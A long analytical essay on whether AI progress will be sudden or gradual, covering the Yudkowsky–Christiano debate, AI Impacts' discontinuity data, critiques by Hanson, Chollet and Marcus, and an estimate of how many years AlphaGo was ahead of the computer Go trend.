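Explosives and telecommunications are near opposite extremes in how suddenly they improved. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. In telecommunications, the researchers multiplied the amount of information a link could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found no jump of even ten years ahead of the trend between 1840 and 2015. Total capacity across the Atlantic grew just as smoothly from 1956 to 2018, even though cable companies switched from copper to optical fibre. A new technology can therefore take over without disturbing the trend, though Yudkowsky is right that a new idea can transform performance.

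But telecommunications also had one of the largest jumps in the study, on a different measure. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend, because until then messages had gone by ship.

Explosives are a difficult case for Christiano, because governments at war had strong reasons to spend money on them and the technical measure still jumped. He calls nuclear weapons the outer limit of what seems plausible. He notes that the country that built them did about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and that the project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars. He thinks a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made the bomb significantly but not absurdly better value than ordinary weapons. AI Impacts likewise found no clear jump in cost-effectiveness, though it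 describes the evidence as weak. Yudkowsky replied that one can always find some graph on which nuclear weapons look like normal progress.

The discontinuities were also much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts distinguished measures of a single feature, which is good to have but not the main point of a product, from measures of something close to the product's whole purpose.

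| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity over ten years | Discontinuities over ten years | Of these, over a hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features of products, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Basic technical features, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Overall performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
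| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

This pattern fits Christiano's view fairly well. Somebody who really wants the world's tallest building can get it by giving up other things, so the record can jump without much change in what builders know. Overall performance, which is what customers pay for, is harder to raise this way. But the study included only six trends in overall performance. Its total of 88 discontinuities also makes jumps in features look more common than they are, because four overlapping measures of the height of structures had between five and eight each. The study doesn't sort trends by how many people were working on them or how much they spent, so it tests his claim about crowded fields only indirectly.

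AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often progress in similar technologies jumps. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so the share with a large, robust jump should be lower in a random sample than the twelve in 38 they found. The bound is loose partly because they examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. They also expect that many minor errors remain in the data.

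The size of a ten-year discontinuity depends on how fast the field is moving. A measure that improves by 1% a year improves by about 10% in ten years, while one that doubles every year improves by a factor of 1,024. If a measure doubles every year, a tenfold jump would put it only a little over three years ahead of the trend, so the study would not count it, though it could matter enormously. An absence of ten-year discontinuities in AI would therefore not rule out large, sudden improvements.

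Two of the completed cases are about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The other is AlexNet, a neural network that won a contest in labelling photographs in 2012 and, in Christiano's words, brought "giant fast changes in people's views". It was not ten years ahead of the trend either, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. Go is not among the completed cases, so the study doesn't show whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity.

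### A crowded field and a neglected method

In his best reply, Yudkowsky accepts most of this but argues that a field may be full of people and money while hardly anybody is working on the method that eventually wins. In his example, an investor long before civilisation wants the fastest animal on Earth. He puts his money into the muscles and tendons of cheetahs and sees no reason to copy humans, who are rather slow. Humans became faster than cheetahs only when they were clever enough to build vehicles, and by then they had taken over most of the planet. Similarly, companies might spend billions on factory robots and self-driving cars while a small group develops something that looks unprofitable until it is close to being able to do everything.

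He asked whether Christiano's view depends on the winning line of research being in the mainstream. Christiano replied, "Something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption."

He believed this partly because, as the stakes rise, investors also fund speculative methods that don't pay yet. A method can attract them without being the best way to do anything useful. Even if it needed up to four times as much data as the best method for tasks people care about, that would be enough to make a lot of people extremely excited. He also expected anything close to transforming the economy to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

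His other reason is that an early, mediocre version of general AI would already be very valuable for research. He said the cheetah story is about when AI becomes a better robot, but he cares more about when it starts helping people design robots and AI systems. He expects this help to begin years before AI could take over the world, and to attract huge investment. Yudkowsky thought that if a machine could replace human designers, the world was about to end or already had.

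Neither man could settle this with the evidence they had, because it depends on what a half-finished general intelligence can do. Investors will notice it in time if it is moderately useful, but they may well not if it is nearly useless until the last component is added, as Yudkowsky suspects.

Yudkowsky also doubts that investors are as alert as the argument requires. In September 2021, prices were swinging sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company that he had been reading about for weeks. He asked why the much smaller number of people who invest in AI would smooth out its progress in advance if professional traders react so late to public news. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had fallen by only about 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening. Yudkowsky said he meant the wider swings closer to Evergrande. He also thought that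 the software industry of 1980 to 2000, when small teams often beat big corporations, contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano didn't answer that point and said he would rather make predictions.

### Testing the view in advance

This view risks becoming circular, because whenever a field advances suddenly, a gradualist can say that too few people were working on it. Yudkowsky raised this problem with machine translation. If a small company suddenly produced much better translations than anyone else, translation could be called crowded, because so many people work on language models, or neglected, because it earns so little. Christiano said that to decide, he would need to know how many people Google had working on translation and how much money translation made. He also thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google's product.

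Christiano said that a big application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. The bigger the application and the less crowded the field, the stronger the challenge would be. He offered to bet on almost anything, including language benchmarks, industrial robots and translation. Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event to bet on, because whenever he tried, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano expected later. Yudkowsky admitted that his own view had the same problem, since he thinks most of the future is unpredictable.

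Christiano's view got one small, unplanned test in early November 2021, when Yudkowsky came across EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. He believed that MuZero, a DeepMind program in the same family as AlphaZero, had used 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that if the result was true, it seemed to falsify Christiano's view outright.

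The comparison turned out to be misleading. The figure of 200 million frames applied only to a more efficient version of MuZero, which replayed past frames, while the ordinary version needed 20 billion. MuZero had also apparently reached a higher level of play. Gwern estimated that the more efficient version would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so he didn't consider another factor of four unusual. He said he would be surprised if DeepMind had made a serious effort on the same measure in 2020 and failed. Later that day Beth Barnes, another participant, relayed a DeepMind friend's account that the company had tried the main idea before it was concentrating on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind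 also published similar results at about that time.

Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary for software and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". He meant that evidence counts in favour of whoever gave it the higher probability beforehand. Suppose Christiano gives a 10% chance to a big jump in some field next year, and Yudkowsky gives 30%. A jump would shift the odds by a factor of three towards Yudkowsky, while the absence of one would shift them by 90/70, or about 1.3, towards Christiano. It takes between four and five uneventful results to cancel one jump, so one spectacular program or one quiet year should not settle the matter. Christiano complained that his opponents cited the jumps but never counted the uneventful results against their own view.

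EfficientZero was a fair but minor test of Christiano's view, because he named the fact that mattered before anyone had checked it. For other cases, he listed how fast progress had been, how many people had worked on that exact measure, and how large the new project was as things to look at. Anyone who wants to test his view can write these down before a result comes in.

His account of Go doesn't have that advantage, because he gave it more than five years after Lee Sedol's defeat. He said he shouldn't get too much credit for explaining it afterwards.

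## The view that games say little about other work

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about why Go programs improved so quickly, but both treat those programs as evidence about AI in general. Other writers doubt that Go is much evidence about other fields. Between 2017 and 2019, Robin Hanson, the AI researcher François Chollet and the psychologist Gary Marcus each gave a different reason. A simpler objection is that Go is a closed system.

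### One more tool

Hanson soon replied to Yudkowsky's 2017 post about AlphaGo Zero. He already accepted that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small AI system could outdo the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

Hanson pointed out that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than anyone can, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, makes better predictions than people do. Nobody takes this as a sign that general intelligence is close. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He expected more, and thought that adding one is little evidence of how many general intelligence would need.

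He also thought that good tools are not enough, because programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complications is usually the hardest part. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he added that most of the value of tools lies in the more specific ones. One reader of his 2017 reply compared his view to a toolbox of things like saws and screwdrivers, each of which does a small part of many jobs. A much better saw helps with building a wardrobe, but no tool in the box can build one by itself.

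This is a good reason not to infer much about the whole economy from one program. But Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero only as an addition to the toolbox, when it also made other tools unnecessary. Earlier programs had needed separate networks, human games and hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero replaced all of these with one network and tree search. If the same thing happened in other fields, broad competence would require fewer tools.

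Hanson granted that neither his view nor the opposite one was easy to refute. He said the best evidence would be how complicated strong and broad systems turn out to be. In 2017 the human brain was arguably the only such system.

### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that machines can beat people at games but argues that a system's skill at a task it has already practised is a poor guide to its intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Developers can raise a system's skill at one task as much as they like by writing in knowledge or adding training data, without making the system any better at learning something else.

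His simplest example is a program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. If the stored situations are close enough together, the program plays well. Adding more of them makes it better at this game but no better at learning another.

Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

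People infer intelligence from skill because the inference works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful elsewhere. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed planning, perception and several kinds of learning among the things that chess involves. Chollet replies that humans use these abilities to play chess, but a program can take shortcuts. Deep Blue took such shortcuts, and its builders learned little that applied to anything except similar board games.

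Chollet's argument is fairer than Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue, though the two may sound alike. Hofstadter lowered his opinion of chess after a machine had mastered it, whereas Chollet says in advance what would count as intelligence. He argues that a test of intelligence should consist of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before, and he built such a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

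Chollet says that performance on a task is the right measure if the task is all one wants. A hospital that needs a program to find tumours in scans doesn't need it to be able to learn chess. His definition therefore leaves room for machines to surpass people at a particular job, perhaps very quickly, wherever developers have the resources to build in enough skill. But it undermines the inference from winning at Go to succeeding at work that keeps changing, such as running a company, because learning new tasks is a large part of that work.

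### What DeepMind built in

DeepMind called its paper on AlphaGo Zero "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" and said that the program had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this was an overstatement. He describes what a person or a machine can do as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

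Here a stands for the algorithms it starts with, r for its built-in ways of representing things, k for its built-in knowledge and e for its experience. In a true blank slate, r and k are zero, a is very small, and everything else comes from e. AlphaGo Zero was not like this, because its programmers had supplied several things:

- the rules of Go and a representation of the board
- tree search, which the program didn't have to discover
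- convolution, a network design that lets a program recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board
- a procedure that made use of the board's symmetry, since a Go position has the same value when someone rotates or reflects it.

The last of these doesn't work for chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so people at DeepMind had to decide to leave it out when they applied the method to that game. Marcus adds that the program might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size or to try to lose, while a person could attempt either immediately.

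Marcus also compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It was not given the rules and did not use tree search. He assumes that this program could not have mastered Go without changes, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero owed some of its strength to what people had built in. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and never reported the failure. His conclusion is plausible, but he had no published experiment to support it.

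Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He says he has a weaker case that building in the right knowledge helps, because nobody had systematically looked for the kinds of knowledge that would help across many different problems.

Marcus's stronger point weakens Yudkowsky's argument only somewhat, because tree search and convolution came from computer scientists, not Go masters. It does more to weaken the idea that the same program could work in any field. Marcus expects the program to work for other two-player games without chance or hidden information, but thinks it may fail even at some other games. In the board game Diplomacy, for instance, players must form coalitions, so they need to understand what other people want. Poker has hidden cards, and DeepStack, a successful poker program from 2017, needed different built-in structures.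 But DeepStack's success suggests that researchers can sometimes work out what to build in for a new kind of problem.

### Free practice and a clear winner

Go gives a learning program three advantages. The rules are complete, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. The program can play a huge number of practice games, and losing harms nobody. Each game also has a clear winner, so the program's success can always be measured. Most work lacks at least one of these advantages. A trainee manager, for example, can't run the same company a million times, and may never find out whether a decision was good.

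Fast simulated practice alone makes an enormous difference. Playing a million one-hour games back to back would take 114 years, so AlphaGo Zero would have needed centuries to play its training games at a human pace.

Besides pointing out that people needed centuries to learn Go under the same rules, Yudkowsky asks what someone must believe to expect AI to progress slowly in other fields. He says they must assume that the world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. They must also assume that AI can't quickly absorb what people already know, although people learn it from one another. Yudkowsky wanted this written down as a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

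Some later evidence counts against the part of this view about absorbing knowledge. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and the models learn much of it in a single training run. Knowledge that exists only as practical skill, or that nobody has recorded, is harder to pass on this way.

The argument about facts that are hard to get holds up better, partly because it also applies to facts that are merely slow to arrive. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, says in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that people can invent as many cancer compounds as they want and still have to go through years of clinical trials and approvals. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a doctor has to wait just as long to see whether patients survive for five years. It might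 save a lot of time by choosing better compounds and so needing fewer trials, but it can't get a trial's results by playing against itself.

Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaGo is not a general AI and lacks whatever makes people so much more adaptable. He argues that if progress was this fast without that quality, nobody should expect progress to be slow and confined to one field at a time once AI has it. But AlphaGo Zero may have learned so fast because its task was so narrow, and Hanson's view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly.

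### Hanson's position after language models

Hanson had asked for evidence from a broad artificial system whose complexity people could examine. Language models provided that kind of evidence, and it contradicts much of what he said about combining tools. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an assessment written about fifteen years after the debate began, describes OpenAI's GPT-3 as mostly one giant transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. These models can write, program and help with research without anyone building a separate system for each task. Companies add search engines and other software, but most of the breadth comes from the model itself.

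In 2017, a reader who leaned towards Hanson said it would strongly support Yudkowsky's view if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. GPT-3 came fairly close to this, since it was mostly a larger version of GPT-2.

Yudkowsky has claimed credit for the result, saying that Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist. He remembered arguing that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it. The assessment found neither that argument nor any clear prediction that simple designs would generalise so widely in the record of the debate, which runs from 2008 to 2013. The result therefore looks more like a failure for Hanson than a successful forecast by Yudkowsky.

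Hanson did better on the importance of accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did not need it, but GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of all human writing. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on the data, more than it credits for the design of the model. But Hanson was wrong about how machines would get this knowledge. He had thought highly of Cyc, a project in which people entered facts about the world into a database by hand, and language models have not needed it.

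Hanson also expected progress to come from more computing power and many small improvements, which was much closer to what happened than Yudkowsky's expectation that a few deep insights would be enough. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a person's. As Hanson predicted, developers settled on similar designs, so an improvement to transformers can help with speech and images as well as text, and can help competitors too.

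*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slightly better record overall. One commenter instead thinks Yudkowsky was closer on general designs and on how soon powerful AI would come, and Hanson on computing power and large investments, which seems about right. Hanson's premise that broad competence needs many specialised parts has mostly failed. His conclusion that no small team could leave everyone else behind has held up better, but largely because training a leading model takes so much money and hardware.

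His claim that progress was slow on average is harder to judge. In 2017 he estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), written after language models became famous, he still called both very sudden advances and technologies that broadly improve abilities "quite rare". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a summary of his position that places the great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continue. He expected the transition to take only about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

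According to an opponent's account in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, changing Hanson's mind would require persuading him to use a different measure or to expect automation to take most jobs sooner. By his current measure, change can remain slow while machines surpass people at one task after another. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain only as strong as its weakest link, because the tasks that machines can't yet do hold back the rest.

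Suppose a product requires 100 tasks of one hour each, done one after another, and machines need almost no time for the tasks they take over. With 50 tasks automated, the product takes about 50 hours, or half as long. With 90 automated, production is about ten times as fast as it was originally, and with 99, about a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, even if machines take over tasks at a steady rate.

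Jones, who took leave from Stanford in mid-2026 to work for Anthropic, notes that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links, though he expects this to take decades. If he is right, Hanson's measure is a reasonable guide to when AI will transform the economy. But machines could beat the best people in dozens of fields before the average moved much, so the measure is a poor guide to when that will happen in a particular field.

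## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go

Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go, and Christiano grants that DeepMind's later programs got years ahead of the trend. It is harder to say how many years, because the answer depends on how strong the earlier programs were, how fast they had been improving, and whether it is fair to compare a program running on hundreds of processors with rivals running on a few dozen.

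### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks. *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), explains that the networks made an enormous search manageable. Given a position, the policy network estimates how likely a strong player would be to choose each possible move, and the value network estimates who will win.

The policy network reduces the number of moves the program has to consider at each turn. If only five moves per turn deserve attention, looking four turns ahead means 625 sequences instead of 3.9 billion. The value network reduces how far ahead the program has to look, because it can estimate the winner long before the game ends. The search then works roughly like this:

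1. Starting from the current position, AlphaGo follows a line of moves. It favours moves that have done well so far, and moves that the policy network rates highly but that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, the policy network proposes the next moves.
3. The value network estimates the chance of winning from there. AlphaGo also plays the game out to the end with quick, simple moves, and combines the two results.
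4. It adds the combined result to the record of every move on the line, and starts again from the top.
5. When time runs out, it plays the move that did best in these simulations.

Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 10%. AlphaGo explores A more at first, and the positions after it give an average winning chance of 45%. The few lines it has tried after B average 60%, so it starts exploring B more. It then finds a strong reply to B that lowers B's average to 40%, and goes back to A. The search starts with the moves the policy network prefers, but it can end up favoring a different one.

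DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts. The network learned to predict the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. DeepMind then improved it by having versions of it play each other and reinforcing the moves that led to wins. In a discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues on the Go programmers' mailing list, Petr Baudis noted that this improved version seemed to be used only to produce training data for the value network, which learned from 30 million games of self-play. If so, the moves AlphaGo considered in a match still came from a network that had learned by imitating people.

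The networks replaced specific parts of human intuition. Strong players notice promising moves at once, as de Groot found in chess, and the policy network does something similar. The value network scores positions numerically, which I. J. Good had wanted in 1965. One programmer on the mailing list called it amazing because it did "what computer go failed at for over 20 years".

But quick judgement alone was not enough. Facebook's program darkforest had a similar policy network, and according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), the network alone held a stable rank of 3 dan, a strong amateur rank, on the online Go server KGS. With tree search, the program reached 5 dan. Darren Cook, another member of the mailing list, picked out figures from the AlphaGo paper that showed how much each part contributed on a single machine. Removing the policy network lowered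 AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points, removing the quick playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. One can't add these figures up, since the parts do some of the same work. With any two of the three parts, AlphaGo was still stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best commercial programs.

AlphaGo Zero did not use quick playouts, and it learned without human games. People could therefore no longer claim that the program's intuition came from human experts.

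### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who held the second-lowest of the nine professional dan ranks. They played in private at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015, and AlphaGo won all five games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016.

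Fan and AlphaGo also played five informal games with less time, and Fan won two. Hideki Kato, a Go programmer, thought the time limits made little difference to the program, because it probably used about 30 seconds a move in both cases. If he was right, the combined score of 8–2 is a better guide to AlphaGo's strength than the formal score of 5–0.

Fan ranked far below the top players. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), a discussion on a Go forum, one player put Fan at 539th in the world with a rating of 2984, and suspected that even this was too high. Lee Sedol's rating was around 3500, so he should have scored about 95% against Fan. Many strong players looked at Fan's games and expected Lee to win easily. According to a comment that Cook passed on to the mailing list, Ke Jie, a young Chinese world champion, gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance.

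That estimate was reasonable for the program Ke had seen. A score of 8–2 corresponds to an advantage of 241 rating points, which would put the October version at about 3225. Against a player rated 3500, that version should win about 17% of its games, giving it about a 4% chance of winning at least three out of five.

But DeepMind had five more months to work on AlphaGo, and in March 2016 it beat Lee 4–1. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. A 4–1 score again corresponds to an advantage of 241 points, which puts the March version at about 3740, roughly 500 points above the October one. Five or ten games are far too few for an exact rating, but such a large improvement in five months is hard to attribute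 to luck.

In May 2017 a later version beat Ke, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of a match in Wuzhen, China. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke, a lead of about 363 Elo points. Grace uses this result to argue that 2017 is a safe date for when programs surpassed the best human. Three wins over Ke don't prove that the May version was stronger than he was. But if that version would win more than 11% of a long series against him, AlphaGo Zero would win more than half.

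### Computer Go before AlphaGo

The strength of older Go programs is hard to measure because they rarely played in human tournaments. The best record comes from publicised games between people and leading programs. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts these games on a single scale, based on the extra stones a weaker player can start with. One amateur grade is assumed to be worth one extra stone, and one professional grade a third of a stone. On this scale, a professional of the lowest rank equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan, and a 9-dan professional equals an amateur of 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ amateur grades.

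At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, a handicap of 11 stones. Handtalk won two of the three games, which puts it at roughly 6 kyu, the level of a decent club player. (Kyu grades count down to 1 kyu, and 1 dan comes next.)

From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs. A faster processor let a chess program look further ahead, but a Go program couldn't evaluate the extra positions it reached. In 2006 programmers got around this with UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It relies on the random playouts that Gwern described and spends most of them on the moves that have had the best results so far. More processing power allows more playouts, which give a better estimate of how good each move is, and programmers can divide the work among many processors.

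Go programs made large gains before AlphaGo. In 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap. On the site's scale, both wins suggest a strength of about 5½ dan. This may slightly overstate the programs' strength, because both men had won their major titles decades earlier and professionals keep their ranks as they age.

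*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage's analysis from the eve of the match with Lee, finds that growth in the highest ranks programs achieved on KGS then slowed. The University of Alberta's *AlphaGo*, a page of notes on computer Go, says that before AlphaGo, top professionals still beat the top programs even after giving them a three-stone handicap, which suggests the programs were still below 6½ dan.

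Neural networks restarted progress in computer Go. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a network on professional games in 2014, and without any search it won 86% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program. In February 2015, another programmer wrote to a mailing list about training a network to predict who would win, which is the idea behind AlphaGo's value network.

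Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook started work on darkforest in May 2015. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reports that an early version, darkfores1, won 47 of 57 games against 1-dan players and 18 of 29 against 3-dan players on KGS. A later version with tree search, darkfmcts3, held a solid 5-dan rank, which Brundage says was two or three grades above the level of a few months earlier. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016.

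Others besides DeepMind had therefore seen what neural networks could do for Go. Brundage thinks the Facebook program and Zen19X slightly reduce the apparent size of AlphaGo's lead but don't eliminate it. Results from the months after the announcement support his view. According to the same forum discussion that gave Fan's ranking, Crazy Stone lost an even game in mid-2016 to a professional ranked 574th in the world, slightly below Fan. AlphaGo had beaten Fan eight months earlier.

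### How many years AlphaGo was ahead

One can estimate the size of the break in years by dividing AlphaGo's lead over other programs, in stones, by the number of stones that programs had been gaining per year.

Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won all but one of 500 games against the best other programs, and that it still beat them when they had four free moves at the start. If this four-stone handicap is worth 3½ stones, AlphaGo was at least 3½ stones stronger than those programs.

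The 500 games suggest an even bigger lead. A record of 499 wins and one loss corresponds to a lead of 1,079 Elo points. Lee and Fan were about 516 points and 2⅓ stones apart on the site's scale, so a stone was worth about 220 points. That makes the lead nearly five stones. But a second loss would have cut the estimate by 120 points, so the handicap games are safer to use.

The earlier rate of progress is more debatable, and three choices are defensible:

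- Over the long run, programs went from about 6 kyu at the end of 1997 to about 6 dan in late 2015. That is 11 grades in 18 years, or 0.61 stones a year.
- During the slowdown, they went from about 5½ dan in 2012 to at most 6½ dan in 2015. That is no more than a third of a stone a year.
- During the fast years after 2006, they gained at most 1.75 stones a year. This assumes that they had made no progress at all between 1997 and 2006 and then gained 10½ grades in six years, so it is certainly too high.

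At the long-run rate of 0.61 stones a year, a lead of 3½ stones equals 5.7 years of progress. The programs AlphaGo was compared with were from about the same time, so there is almost no elapsed time to subtract from that figure.

The table repeats the calculation for other comparisons, two of which need further assumptions. Zen19X, the new version, is assumed to be one stone better than the Zen that AlphaGo had beaten. AlphaGo with a single graphics processor (GPU) is assumed to have a lead of half a stone, because Brundage judged this version only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. For the matches against Fan and Lee, the scores of 8–2 and 4–1 are converted into stones and compared with programs at 6 dan.

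| Comparison | Lead in stones | Years at the fast rate (1.75) | Years at the long-run rate (0.61) | Years at the slow rate (0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine, against commercial programs | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| The same, against Zen19X | 2.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| AlphaGo with one GPU, against commercial programs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| October 2015 version, judged by its games with Fan | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
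| March 2016 version, judged by its games with Lee | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 12.3 |

AlphaGo was more than ten years ahead of the trend, the level that AI Impacts calls substantial, only if the trend is based on the slow years from 2012 to 2015. That seems a poor choice, because three years is a short time to establish a trend and the ranks are too coarse to measure small gains. The long-run rate averages over a stall, a burst and another slowdown, and programs may never have improved at that pace for long. It is still probably the fairest of the three rates, and it puts the March version six or seven years ahead.

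The games with Fan suggest a smaller lead for AlphaGo than the games between programs do, even though Fan faced a version running on many machines. One possible reason is that Go programs shared weaknesses. Baudis pointed out that Crazy Stone and Zen were bad at complicated local fights, so they might not exploit mistakes by AlphaGo that a strong person would notice. A lead over other programs can therefore exaggerate how much a program has improved against people.

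The two versions of AlphaGo also differ in strength by more than two stones. DeepMind made that improvement in five months, while at the long-run rate it would have taken nearly four years. It is probably better evidence of sudden progress than the more famous gap between AlphaGo and the programs before it.

### Hardware, data and people

AlphaGo also had far more hardware, data and effort behind it than any earlier Go program. Brundage argues that the comparison should be adjusted for these differences before anyone concludes much about progress in AI methods.

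AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on its hardware. DeepMind tested it on machines ranging from 48 ordinary processors and one GPU to 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. Its rating rose from about 2200 to well over 3000, which Brundage describes as the difference between an amateur and a professional. A player with an 800-point lead is expected to win 99% of games. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though the biggest version of darkfmcts3 used 64 GPUs.

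He concludes that on equal hardware AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests. Nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster to check. He also concludes that if DeepMind had started the same project ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in one leap, with the same basic methods.

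But the effects of hardware and methods are hard to separate. Baudis at first thought that computing power was the main reason for AlphaGo's success, then partly corrected himself. He wrote that anyone who had tried to run Monte Carlo tree search on a cluster knew how hard it was to gain strength from extra machines. He also thought the paper undersold how well AlphaGo's approach used more computing power in training. If the older programs could not have gained several hundred rating points from 280 GPUs, then some of the improvement Brundage attributes to hardware came from better methods.

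Brundage thought that AlphaGo might owe a good deal to the many human games DeepMind had collected from KGS. He wrote that nobody could know how much until DeepMind trained a program by self-play alone. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero this way, and human games turned out to be unnecessary, though they may still have helped DeepMind build the first version sooner.

AlphaGo Zero does not weaken the point about hardware. According to OpenAI, the amount of computing used to train well-known AI systems grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

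The size of the team mattered too. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two people on darkforest. The AlphaGo team was also unusually well prepared. David Silver had co-written an influential 2007 paper on improving Monte Carlo tree search in Go, and Aja Huang had written Erica, a strong Go program. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result just by applying its Atari program to Go.

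All this fits Christiano's explanation that hardly anyone had been investing in Go. But Simon Lucas, a researcher on games and AI, congratulated DeepMind on the mailing list and wrote that he was struggling to think of another "reasonably mature and strongly contested" challenge in which a new system had improved so much on the old ones. Both descriptions are fair, because good programmers had been competing to write Go programs for decades, but mostly alone or in very small teams and with ordinary computers.

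These adjustments matter a great deal for estimating how fast AI methods are improving. They also matter for predicting the next case, because a company can repeat a sudden increase in spending in any neglected field more easily than it can arrange a breakthrough in method. They make no difference to a professional who is about to lose to the program, because he faces the whole project, including the 280 GPUs.

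### Chess ratings over the same decades

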